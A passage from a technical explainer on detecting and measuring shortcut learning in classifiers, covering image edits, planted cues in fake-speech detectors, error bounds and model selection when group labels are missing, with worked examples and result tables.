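The simplest edit is an overlay. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They noticed that many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, such as the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in the validation set does. To test whether classifiers use the watermark, they built a test set called ImageNet-W by placing a similar transparent watermark over the centre of every validation image.

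Adding the watermark lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The drop alone doesn't prove that the models treat the watermark as evidence of a carton, since text across the middle of a picture also obscures the object.

Adding the watermark raised the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" from 0.07% to about 7.6%, and raised its accuracy on real cartons by 40 percentage points. Obscuring part of a carton should make it harder to recognise, so the watermark must have served as evidence for the class. The change in probability can be measured without class labels, unlike the change in accuracy.

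The overall drop in accuracy can be misleading. For one version of CLIP, a general image-and-text model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so most of the drop probably has another cause. Accuracy on real cartons rose by 12 points, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because 12 points is only six of the validation set's 50 carton images.

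All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones. However, more data may not remove this shortcut, since Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion web images used to train some versions of CLIP.

### Edits made by image generators

Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray is harder than adding a watermark, because the edit has to fill in what was behind the pacemaker. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. The method, FastDiME, adds noise to a real X-ray and then removes it, while a classifier trained to recognise pacemakers steers each step towards an image without one. An automatic mask limits the changes to a small region. FastDiME edited five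 photographs of faces in about 14 seconds, compared with about 219 seconds for an earlier method, DiME.

To check that such edits measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers trained classifiers on three versions of each dataset, with the shortcut in 100%, 75% or 50% (balanced) of the positive examples. They then edited balanced test images and measured the average absolute change in predicted probability.

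| Class and suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The absolute change grows with the bias in all four tasks, but it doesn't fall to zero when the training data are balanced. For the most biased pacemaker classifier, removing pacemakers lowered the predicted probability of disease by an average of 0.40, and adding them raised it by 0.26. For the balanced classifier, both signed averages were within 0.02 of zero, so its absolute change of 0.12 consists mostly of increases and decreases that cancel out. These are probably side effects of the editing. A developer who looked only at absolute changes could mistake a sound classifier for a faulty one.

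FastDiME needs images labelled for the shortcut to train the classifier that steers its edits, but it doesn't need diagnoses for the test images. If most patients with pacemakers in the training images are ill, the edits may remove signs of illness along with the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the steering classifier for the medical datasets only on patients with the disease. They also show face images in which the edits changed more than the smile.

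Edits can also have the opposite problem and leave the shortcut in place. In 2026, Alavi tested a text-guided image editor, using a vision–language model to decide which edits to accept. At most 0.3% of the accepted edits damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% changed the background to the other type. If 5% of all accepted edits flip the prediction, and failed edits never do, the flip rate among successful edits is between 12% and 36%. Developers should therefore check a sample of the edits before concluding from a low flip rate that a model doesn't rely on the shortcut.

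### Cues planted in the training data

Researchers can also plant a shortcut during training, as *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) does with classifiers that distinguish real speech from synthetic or converted speech. Planting a shortcut shows how readily a type of classifier learns a given cue, but not whether an existing classifier relies on it.

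They altered every training recording in one class, either real or fake speech, for example by adding white noise, and left the other class unchanged. In testing, they altered either the same class or the opposite one. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the classifier misclassifies real and fake speech equally often. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for a classical statistical model, whose error rate was 7.9% when no recordings were altered. The ranges cover results from altering real speech and from altering fake speech.

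| Planted cue | Same class altered in the test | Opposite class altered in the test |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.00–0.01% | 99.98–99.99% |
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 97.9–99.99% |
| Pauses replaced with digital silence | 0.6–2.4% | 82–91% |
| Changed loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% |

An error rate near 100% means the model's predictions depended on the noise and were almost all wrong. The same model would have looked perfect on ordinary validation data. But loudness had little effect on its predictions, so a cue that separates the classes perfectly does not always become a shortcut. Shim and colleagues also tested two neural networks, but their table gives identical error rates for both in every row, which suggests a copying error.

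*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) extends this work from fake speech to voice biometrics.

### Edits that hide real evidence

An edit can lower accuracy by removing a shortcut, hiding the core feature or making the input unfamiliar. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes for a current type of fake-speech detector built on a large pretrained speech network. They edited silence, frequency content and volume, and measured the rise in *detection cost*, a weighted sum of missed fakes and false alarms.

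The researchers mainly suspected silence because its length differed between real and fake recordings in the training data. When they added four seconds of silence to the start of each fake recording, one detector's cost rose by almost 64 times its original value. The cost rose by only 49% for a detector whose training included random trimming of silence. They argue that this edit is a clean test because it leaves the speech unchanged.

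Those ratios exaggerate the contrast, because the first detector started with a cost of 0.004 and the second with 0.203. In absolute terms, the costs rose by about 0.25 and 0.10. So the second detector is less sensitive to silence but still affected by it, and it performs much worse on unedited recordings. On a later dataset, the same edit raised the first detector's cost by only 57%, but the starting value was 0.302, so the absolute increase was about 0.17.

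The length of the edit may also be a problem. Rubio and colleagues say they cut or padded all inputs to about four seconds. If they did this after adding the silence, the silence would have displaced nearly all the speech. Adding silence at the end of the recordings avoids this problem, and it still raised the first detector's cost by almost 44 times its original value.

Removing frequencies below 2 kHz from both real and fake recordings also worsened performance, but this time for every detector, including those trained on recordings with the silence trimmed. The researchers conclude that this edit removed genuine evidence, since much of the information in speech lies in that range. A shortcut shared by all the detectors could produce the same result, so the test can't rule one out.

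For comparison, they tested the detectors on recordings sent through telephone systems, which change the sound of both classes. One common form of telephone compression raised the cost by 81% for the first detector and 68% for the one trained with trimming. The similar increases suggest that unfamiliar sound made both detectors less accurate, whereas changing a shortcut feature should mainly harm the classifiers that learned to use it.

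### Comparing scores with those from harmless edits

Any edit may change a prediction, so a developer needs to know how much change to expect from an edit that shouldn't matter. PEEL, Alavi's method, which also proposes suspected features, therefore compares the effect of changing each suspected feature with that of harmless edits of the same kind, such as replacing one land background with another.

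PEEL measures the change in the *logit*, the score that a network converts into a probability, instead of counting flipped predictions. For each edit, it averages the absolute change over held-out images. It then uses Welch's test, which doesn't assume equal variances, to check whether editing the suspected feature causes a larger average change than the harmless edits do.

Counting flipped predictions can miss a shortcut if another shortcut supports the same prediction. Suppose a classifier adds up three pieces of evidence, with a weight of 1 for the bird and 0.8 each for the background and a watermark. It predicts the right class if the total is positive.

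| What points to the wrong class | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 | right |
| Background | 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.0 | right |
| Watermark | 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 | right |
| Background and watermark | 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 | wrong |

If the developer starts with aligned images and changes one feature at a time, the flip rate is zero for both features. But each edit lowers the score by 1.6, and the classifier fails when both features conflict with the class.

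Alavi observed this in a network trained to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted shortcuts. A test based on flips found none of the shortcuts in three of five training runs, while the logit test found all eight. Ordinary training on bird photographs with a planted watermark gave a similar pattern. Accuracy was 97.3% when only the watermark pointed to the wrong class, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did.

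The logit test can also be too sensitive, because with enough images it will detect changes too small to affect any prediction. The logit is therefore better for finding a dependence, and the flip rate is better for describing how much that dependence affects predictions.

### When an edit changes the class

A flip shows that there was an error only if the edit left the class unchanged. An editor that replaces a background may also turn a landbird into something like a duck. Automated methods therefore use a *validator*, a program that accepts or rejects each edit. A *false accept* is an accepted edit that changed the evidence for the class.

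False accepts can make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose that the true flip rate is 4%, but 5% of accepted edits replace the bird with one of the other class, and the classifier correctly changes its prediction for 90% of those. The measured flip rate is then

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 90% = 8.3%,

more than double the true rate. More than half of the flips come from edits to which the classifier responded correctly.

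Score changes can't reveal whether an edit has changed the class. When Alavi deliberately included an edit that replaced the bird, PEEL flagged it along with the background and the watermark, because a good bird classifier should respond strongly to a different bird. Only an audit of individual edits showed that all 50 bird replacements it checked had changed the class, so PEEL discarded that edit.

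False accepts can do more damage if the developer retrains the classifier on the edited images. A false accept keeps its old label even though the bird has changed, so training on it makes the classifier rely less on the bird. In one experiment, retraining with edited backgrounds but unedited watermarks gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird, that accuracy fell to 63.4%.

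Alavi's simplified linear model explains why. Suppose that the core feature agrees with the label in a share *p* of the training data, and one remaining shortcut agrees in a share *ρ*. False accepts at a rate *δ* reduce the core feature's apparent reliability to *p* − *δ*(2*p* − 1). The classifier fails on conflicting examples once this is no higher than *ρ*, so the false-accept rate must stay below

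(*p* − *ρ*) / (2*p* − 1).

If the bird always matches the label and the watermark matches it 90% of the time, the limit is 10%. If the edits cover every shortcut, nothing competes with the bird, and the limit rises to 50%. In the experiment, accuracy collapsed well before these limits. After seeing the results, Alavi attributed this to the unequal class sizes and calculated new limits of 3% and 21%, which fit better.

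### A bound on error after editing

PEEL's certificate, the error bound mentioned earlier, applies to any kind of classifier and accounts for false accepts. A classifier can misclassify a validly edited input in only two ways. Either it already misclassified the original, or its prediction changed. The error after editing is therefore at most the original error plus the flip rate. Adding allowances for chance and false accepts gives

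error ≤ *ê* + *ε*₁ + (*f̂* + *ε*₂) / (1 − *δ̄*),

where the last term is the largest value over all types of edit. The table explains the terms and gives example values for two types of edit, such as changing the background and changing the watermark.

| Term | Meaning | Example value | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ê* | Error rate on ordinary held-out data | 5% | Class labels for 500 examples |
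| *ε*₁ | Allowance for chance in *ê* | 6.4 points | None beyond the same 500 examples |
| *f̂* | Flip rate among accepted edits | 8% | 500 edits of each type, without class labels |
| *ε*₂ | Allowance for chance in *f̂* | 6.9 points | None beyond the same edits |
| *δ̄* | Upper limit on the false-accept rate | 5% | A judgement on whether each audited edit kept the class |

Both allowances come from the formula √[ln(1/*β*)/(2*n*)], where *n* is the sample size and *β* is the permitted chance that this part of the bound fails. For 95% confidence, the total chance of failure is 5%. The certificate divides this equally between the error rate, the flip rates and the audits, then divides the last two parts between the two types of edit. This makes *β* = 0.05/3 for *ε*₁ and 0.05/6 for *ε*₂. The bound is

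0.05 + 0.064 + (0.08 + 0.069)/0.95 ≈ 0.271,

or about 27%. It assumes that the flip rate is 8% for both types of edit, or lower for one of them.

The 5% limit on false accepts requires about 94 audited edits of each type with no mistakes. If the true false-accept rate were 5%, the chance of finding none in 94 would be 0.95⁹⁴ ≈ 0.8%, just below the permitted 0.05/6. With one mistake, the developer would need about 135. The example therefore takes 500 class labels and 188 judgements about edits, but no group labels.

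The 27% bound would be just over 13% without the allowances for chance, and about 18% with 5,000 labelled examples and 5,000 edits of each type. The formula also makes the allowances larger than necessary when error rates are low. Exact binomial limits would reduce the bound from 27% to roughly 20%, and the proof would still hold.

In Alavi's experiments, the bound always held but was loose. For bird photographs, it was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured error was between 1.6% and 1.8%. For the images of cats and dogs, it averaged 40%, compared with a measured error of 27%.

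The bound covers valid edits of the tested types, applied one at a time, and any mixture of these with ordinary data. It doesn't cover images with both the background and the watermark changed. Alavi also chooses land or water backgrounds at random, so only half of the edited images have a background that conflicts with the class. An average error of 27% could therefore mean an error of up to 54% on that half. A developer who cares most about conflicting examples can instead always switch to the opposite background, though this will usually raise the flip rate.

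Whether the validator accepts an edit must also not depend on what the image shows. If it accepts mainly edits to clear photographs of large birds, the flip rate may be low because those birds are easy to classify. The certificate also assumes that the audit makes no mistakes. Alavi used known image compositions or a second model to judge the edits, but a person would be a safer judge on other data.

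### A shortcut or a harder group

Low accuracy in one group may only mean that the group is harder to classify. If waterbirds on land are hard to recognise because they appear smaller, pasting the same birds at the same size onto water will leave most predictions unchanged. If the classifier relies on the background, many predictions will change to "waterbird". Comparing predictions before and after the edit can therefore distinguish the two explanations without class labels.

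Attributes such as a patient's age affect the whole image and are difficult to edit cleanly. For these, researchers can instead change the training and measure the effect on the accuracy gap between subgroups. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) presents a method of this kind called ShorT, which varies how strongly a network represents an attribute and checks whether the gap changes with it.

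They trained networks to detect excess fluid around the lungs, with a second output that predicted the patient's age. Training this output in the normal way made the shared features represent age more strongly, while reversing its influence had the opposite effect. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

To measure how strongly each network represented age, they froze its features and trained a simple model to predict age from them. They measured the gap as how much the true and false positive rates changed with age. They then computed a rank correlation between the age model's error and the gap. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that represent age more weakly should have a larger error and a smaller gap, so the correlation should be negative.

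| Training data | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (average ages about 3 years apart) | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased (average ages 11 years apart) | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced by age | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A network can represent age without being unfair. Among networks that represented age equally well, the gap was about 24 times as large after training on biased data as after training on balanced data. Finding that a network's features can predict age is therefore not enough to show that the network uses a shortcut.

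Brown and colleagues then applied ShorT to a skin classifier that was less likely to recognise acne in older patients. A shortcut seemed likely because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the network represented age strongly. But the correlation was only −0.18 (p = 0.075), and the researchers concluded that shortcut learning was not the main cause. Acne might instead look different in older patients, or their images or diagnoses might be of lower quality.

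This conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The acne correlation is almost as strong as the −0.22 that the researchers accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original chest data, and the two p-values fall just on either side of 5%. The p-value also depends on the number of networks, so training more of them could make the same weak correlation significant. The large difference between the biased and balanced data is more convincing.

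ShorT needs class labels to measure the gap, attribute values to train the second output, and enough computing power to train many networks. It also defines a shortcut more narrowly. Age can be real evidence of disease, so Brown and colleagues count its effect as a shortcut only if it increases unfairness without considerably improving performance.

### Comparing a classifier with one trained on balanced data

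OSCAR, presented in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025), needs fewer networks. It compares saliency maps from the three kinds described earlier: the tested classifier, a balanced classifier and an attribute network. It divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network, and takes each region's median rank over the test images.

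The tested classifier and the attribute network may rank the regions of an X-ray similarly simply because the lungs fill most of the image. OSCAR therefore calculates a *partial correlation*, which removes the similarity that the balanced classifier can explain. If *r*ₜₐ is the correlation between the tested classifier and the attribute network, and *r*ₜᵦ and *r*ₐᵦ are their correlations with the balanced classifier, the partial correlation is

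(*r*ₜₐ − *r*ₜᵦ*r*ₐᵦ) / √[(1 − *r*ₜᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₐᵦ²)].

For example, suppose the tested classifier and the attribute network have a correlation of 0.6. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with the balanced classifier, their partial correlation is only 0.22. If each has a correlation of 0.3 with it, their partial correlation is 0.56, so the balanced classifier accounts for much less of their similarity.

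The researchers tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, and on chest X-rays, where sex was a shortcut for fluid around the lungs. In the most biased training sets, only 50 of 10,000 images conflicted with the shortcut. For ResNet-50 trained on these sets, the partial correlation was about 0.96 for faces and 0.91 for X-rays. As the researchers raised the share of conflicting images to 40%, the correlation moved towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. Worst-group accuracy rose at the same time, which supports the view that the correlation tracks reliance on the shortcut.

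By contrast, the information about gender in the classifier's features hardly changed. A simple model could predict gender from them with an AUC of 0.982 after the most biased training and 0.972 after balanced training. This agrees with ShorT's finding that representing an attribute is different from relying on it.

OSCAR's statistical test shuffles the regions and checks how often chance produces an equally strong correlation. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling destroys this, so the test may overstate how unusual the observed correlation is. The images must also be aligned so that each region shows roughly the same thing in every image. Since the balanced classifier may still use some shortcuts, Achara and colleagues treat it as an approximate reference and don't claim that all the remaining similarity comes from a shortcut.

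The test images do not need class or attribute labels, because the maps explain the networks' own predictions. Training does require these labels. The balanced X-ray classifier used 10,000 images, 2,500 from each group, far more than a small held-out set contains.

A developer who can train a second classifier on balanced data can also make a simpler comparison if a labelled, balanced test set is available. Suppose the tested classifier is 30 percentage points less accurate on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water. If the gap is still about 30 points for the classifier trained on balanced data, the birds on land are probably harder to recognise. If the gap shrinks to 5 points, most of the original gap probably came from the shortcut. The two training sets should be similar in size and source, since a smaller or cleaner set could also change the gap.

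## Testing with class labels but no group labels

A developer must name a feature before editing it or balancing a set for it. One who knows the class of every held-out example but has no suspected shortcut can't calculate worst-group accuracy, and needs a substitute that uses only the classes. The developer may need it to rank several versions of a classifier and keep the least biased, or to check whether a single classifier has a fault. Ranking only requires a score that rises and falls with worst-group accuracy, but detecting a fault requires one that is visibly low when the classifier does badly on one group, which is much harder to achieve.

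### Why average accuracy favours shortcut users

Most training methods have settings, such as the penalty on large weights or the number of passes through the data. Developers usually train a model with each combination and keep the one with the highest average accuracy on an ordinary validation set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give two reasons why this tends to select a model that relies on the shortcut.

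Ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut correlation as the training data. A method designed to reduce bias often behaves much like ordinary training at some settings, and those settings are likely to score best on such data.

The second concerns when training stops. Networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, so a network often learns the shortcut early and has to unlearn it later. During this unlearning, average accuracy dips temporarily, as described earlier, which can lead a developer to keep a version from too early in training.

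To measure the cost, the researchers define the *price of unawareness*:

price = best worst-group accuracy among all versions tried / worst-group accuracy of the version with the highest average validation accuracy.

Both accuracies come from the test set, where group labels are available. A ratio of 1 means that the missing group labels did not lower the selected classifier's worst-group accuracy. In the worked example, selecting by average accuracy yields the classifier with 60% accuracy in its worst group instead of the one with 96% in every group, so the ratio is 96/60 = 1.6.

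The table gives real values for the two-stage method JTT and for Learning from Failure (LfF). LfF trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased network performs poorly on.

| Method and dataset | Worst-group accuracy of the chosen version | Mean worst-group accuracy over all settings | Price of unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 |
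| LfF, Waterbirds | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 |
| JTT, CelebA | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |
| LfF, CelebA | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |
| Ordinary training, Waterbirds | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 |

The best JTT version on Waterbirds therefore reached about 60%, and the best LfF version on CelebA about 67%. In the first four rows, the chosen version is also worse than the mean over all settings, so picking settings at random would have done slightly better on average. Average accuracy did help in choosing settings for ordinary training, probably because some settings produced networks that were poor in every respect.

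A classifier can be unsound even when better selection of its settings would barely improve it. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, the possible gain from better selection is only 1.03 because no setting gave a much better result. This figure depends on which settings the researchers tried. It is the most that perfect selection could have gained, because they used the test set to find the best setting.

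### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute is *worst-class accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over the classes. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and tested worst-class accuracy as part of that comparison. In one experiment, they stopped training according to different rules and measured how far worst-group accuracy fell below its value at the best possible stopping point.

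| Stopping rule | CelebA | MetaShift | CheXpert | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 points | 1.5 points | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 6.1 points | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 points | 1.9 points | 30.9 points | 15.0 points |

Another comparison used the validation set to choose the settings as well as the stopping point. Choosing by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the final worst-group accuracy by less than 2% on average.

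These results may be due more to unequal class sizes than to shortcuts. The researchers classify only two of the six datasets, CelebA and MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs), as containing a spurious correlation. The other four have rare classes or rare attribute values. On MetaShift, whose classes are roughly equal in size, using worst-class accuracy was only 0.4 points better than using average accuracy, although there was little room for improvement.

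In CelebA, unequal class sizes make a failure on blond men easier to detect. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images but 5.7% of the blond class. If accuracy on blond men falls by 50 points, accuracy on the blond class falls by about 2.9 points, compared with about 0.4 points for average accuracy. Worst-class accuracy gives this group more than six times as much weight as average accuracy does, because the blond class is small.

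When the classes are equal in size, as in the worked example, the weight only doubles. With 95% of each class aligned, the class accuracies are

waterbirds: 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%,

landbirds: 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70% = 97.55%.

The classifier with 60% accuracy on one group has a worst-class accuracy of 96.1%, which would not raise suspicion. Worst-class accuracy also ranks the two classifiers wrongly, because the one with 96% accuracy in every group scores slightly lower, at 96.0%.

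Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, propose the second rule in the table, which is to stop when the average difference between class accuracies is smallest. They report that this causes little or no loss in worst-group accuracy for their training method. They also prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than *ε*, the average difference between class accuracies is at most *ε*, because the accuracy of a class is a weighted average of the accuracies of its groups.

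Groups can differ widely even when classes barely do. In the worked example, the classes differ by only 1.45 points and the groups by up to 39. A large difference between classes does prove that some groups differ, though perhaps only because one class is harder to recognise. A small difference also doesn't mean the classifier is good, since one that is equally poor on everything has no difference at all.

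None of these scores measures *precision*, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, and selecting models by class accuracy can lower it. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For a medical classifier, this could mean more false alarms.

### Groups taken from a biased model

Another approach is to estimate the missing groups. Tsirigotis and colleagues train a second model that they expect to rely on the shortcut, then use its predictions in place of the attribute. If the biased model calls a waterbird a landbird, the bird probably has a land background. For *K* classes, their score is

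balanced accuracy = (1/*K*²) × Σ Acc(*y*, *b*),

where Acc(*y*, *b*) is the tested classifier's accuracy on validation examples whose true class is *y* and which the biased model assigns to class *b*. The sum covers all *K*² pairs. For tasks with few classes, they take the lowest of these accuracies instead of the average.

The next table applies this to 1,000 ordinary images from the worked example. Suppose the biased model follows the background for most but not all images, and the tested classifier's accuracy within each true group doesn't depend on what the biased model predicts.

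| True class | Biased model's prediction | Images | Conflicting images among them | Tested classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | waterbird | 470 | 5 | 97.6% |
| Waterbird | landbird | 30 | 20 | 72.7% |
| Landbird | waterbird | 30 | 20 | 79.7% |
| Landbird | landbird | 470 | 5 | 98.7% |

The average of the four accuracies is 87.2% and the lowest is 72.7%. The true values are 81.75% and 60%. The score understates the fault because one third of the images in the inferred conflicting groups are aligned, which raises the accuracy of those groups. But the score ranks the classifiers correctly, because the one with 96% accuracy in every group scores 96% on both measures.

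The biased model must learn the shortcut without also getting the conflicting examples right. The researchers first train a network on images without labels, then freeze it and fit a linear classifier to the class labels. This classifier can't easily memorise exceptions because the features are frozen. For Waterbirds, they use a network already trained on general photographs.

The researchers used the score to choose settings and stopping points for their own training method, uLA. The table compares uLA with methods whose settings they chose using group labels.

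| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| uLA | none | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| JTT | validation | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Logit correction, similar to uLA | validation | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Without group labels, uLA came within 4.4 points of the closest comparable method on Waterbirds and within 1.6 points on CelebA. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the methods also train their networks differently.

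A more direct test used small photographs in which the type of visual corruption, such as blur, usually matched the class. Across many settings, the validation score had a correlation of 0.82 with group-balanced test accuracy. The correlation was 0.69 when the researchers trained the whole biased network on the class labels, although the two 95% intervals overlap slightly. They explain that a fully trained biased network may fit the training set completely, and the score then differs little from ordinary validation accuracy.

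### Inferring environments from the classifier's outputs

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use the outputs of the original classifier instead of a separate biased model. Their method, EVaLS, keeps the trained network fixed and retrains only its last layer:

1. Split the held-out data, which have class labels, into two parts.
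2. In the first part, select the *k* examples with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest loss in each class. Conflicting examples tend to have high losses and aligned ones low losses, so the selection should be better balanced than the original data.
3. Retrain the last layer on the selected examples, trying several values of *k* and other settings.
4. Divide the second part into two "environments", in which the relation between the original classifier's outputs and the true class differs strongly, then divide each environment by class.
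5. Keep the retrained version whose lowest accuracy over these subsets is highest.

They also ran the method with true group labels in the last step, so their results show the effect of using those labels for selection alone.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | EVaLS with inferred environments | EVaLS with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | 47.4% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
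| UrbanCars | 18.7% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

On all three datasets, worst-group accuracy with inferred environments is within 1.4 points of the result with group labels. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, which was 3.1 points for inferred environments on Waterbirds. On these datasets, group labels helped little in choosing between versions.

The environments don't have to match the true groups closely. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how much the two environments differed in their share of conflicting examples within a class. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with shortcuts, but it was only 0.8 points for the rarer class in CivilComments (online comments) and between 1 and 2 points for two of the three classes in MNLI (sentence pairs). With differences this small, the lowest accuracy over the environments contains almost no information about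 the groups, so they exclude both datasets from this version of the method.

They also tested the case where a developer has group labels for only one of two shortcuts. Each image combined a photograph, which determined the class, with a coloured digit or item of clothing underneath. The type of item and its colour were both shortcuts, but only the type had group labels. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, retraining the last layer on a set balanced only for the labelled shortcut gave a worst-group accuracy 34.55% lower than balancing for both. EVaLS did better without group labels than with group labels for the item type alone. Using group labels for one shortcut can therefore lead to selecting a version that still relies on another.

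### When inferred groups hide a fault

Inferred groups reveal a shortcut only if the biased model used to infer them relies on the same shortcut. Suppose the tested classifier relies on the background, but the biased model relies on a watermark that is unrelated to the background within each class. Each inferred group will then have about the same 5% of conflicting backgrounds as its class. The tested classifier will score about 96.1% in both waterbird groups and 97.55% in both landbird groups. The average is 96.8%, the same as on the ordinary set, so it does not reveal the shortcut.

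This is circular because the developer needs the groups to find out which shortcut a model uses, but can't trust the groups before knowing that the two models share a shortcut. Using the same biased model for training and validation, as uLA does, makes the problem worse, because a shortcut that the biased model misses will go uncorrected in training and won't show up in the validation score.

Groups inferred from the tested classifier's own outputs match that classifier at first, but may not after its last layer is retrained. The environments in EVaLS reflect what the original last layer relied on. A retrained last layer may rely on something else, which the environments were not designed to detect.

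It is also risky to assume that a briefly trained network is more biased than a fully trained one. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell as training continued, so the network's early mistakes were a poor guide to the groups it would get wrong at the end. Worst-group accuracy was 65.8% when they adjusted the last layer using examples that the briefly trained network misclassified, compared with 80.5% when they used randomly chosen examples.

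### When inferred groups suggest a fault that isn't there

Inferred groups can also make a classifier appear to rely on a shortcut when it doesn't, because two models often fail on the same difficult images. Suppose there is no shortcut, but 4% of the images in each class are blurred. The tested classifier and the second model each classify half of the blurred images and 99% of the clear ones correctly, and their errors are otherwise independent. The second model then misclassifies 2.96% of the images, and about two-thirds of those are blurred. The tested classifier's accuracy is about 66% on the images the second model misclassifies, and 98% on the rest.

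That difference of 32 points is larger than the one between the waterbird groups in the table above, where there was a shortcut. Low accuracy in an inferred group is therefore a reason to look at the images, as with the slices described earlier, but doesn't show that a shortcut is responsible. In the extreme case, a developer who forms groups from the tested classifier's own right and wrong predictions will find groups with 0% accuracy if the classifier makes any mistakes.

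This problem matters less for ranking versions. If the blurred images are equally hard for every version, they lower every score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. A score can therefore be useful for choosing between versions even when its absolute value means very little.

### What class accuracy shows on a balanced set

A group-balanced set makes detection much easier, even when the developer has only the class labels. The supplier may have balanced the set for an attribute without sharing the attribute's values, as in the earlier hospital example. The developer can then compare the model's accuracy on one class in the ordinary set, *O*, with its accuracy on the same class in the balanced set, *B*.

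If the attribute has two values, the class contains two groups. *O* is a weighted average of their accuracies, so the more accurate group must have an accuracy between *O* and 100%. On the balanced set, the two groups are equal in size, so their accuracies average *B*. The accuracy of the worse group must therefore satisfy

2*B* − 100% ≤ worse group ≤ 2*B* − *O*.

In the worked example, waterbird accuracy is 96.1% on the ordinary set and 79% on the balanced set. Accuracy on the worse group must therefore be between 58% and 61.9%, and it is actually 60%. Landbird accuracy is 97.55% on the ordinary set and 84.5% on the balanced set, which puts the worse group between 69% and 71.45%, and its actual accuracy is 70%. The developer learns how bad the fault is without knowing what the attribute is or which images conflict with it.

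By comparison, a developer using the ordinary set alone could conclude only that accuracy on conflicting waterbirds was between 22% and 100%, even knowing that they made up 5% of waterbirds.

As with the earlier calculations, the examples within each group must be similar in the two sets. A sampling error of one point in *B* moves both limits by two points. With 100 waterbirds in the balanced set, the 95% uncertainty in each limit is about 16 points, which is still small enough to distinguish a group at 60% from one at 96%.

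*B* will also be close to *O* if the classifier's shortcut relies on an attribute that the supplier did not balance, so a small drop does not rule out shortcuts based on other attributes.

### Retraining the last layer as a probe

Accuracy can drop because the network failed to learn the core feature, or because it learned the feature but relies too much on the shortcut. Retraining the last layer can help distinguish these cases. The last layer combines the features computed by the rest of the network, so if a new last layer trained on the same frozen features does much better, those features already contained the evidence the classifier needed.

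The best-known version, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), retrains the last layer on a group-balanced held-out set. LaBonte and colleagues tested whether balancing only the classes is enough. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the usual four datasets.

| Data for retraining the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training with balanced classes) | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
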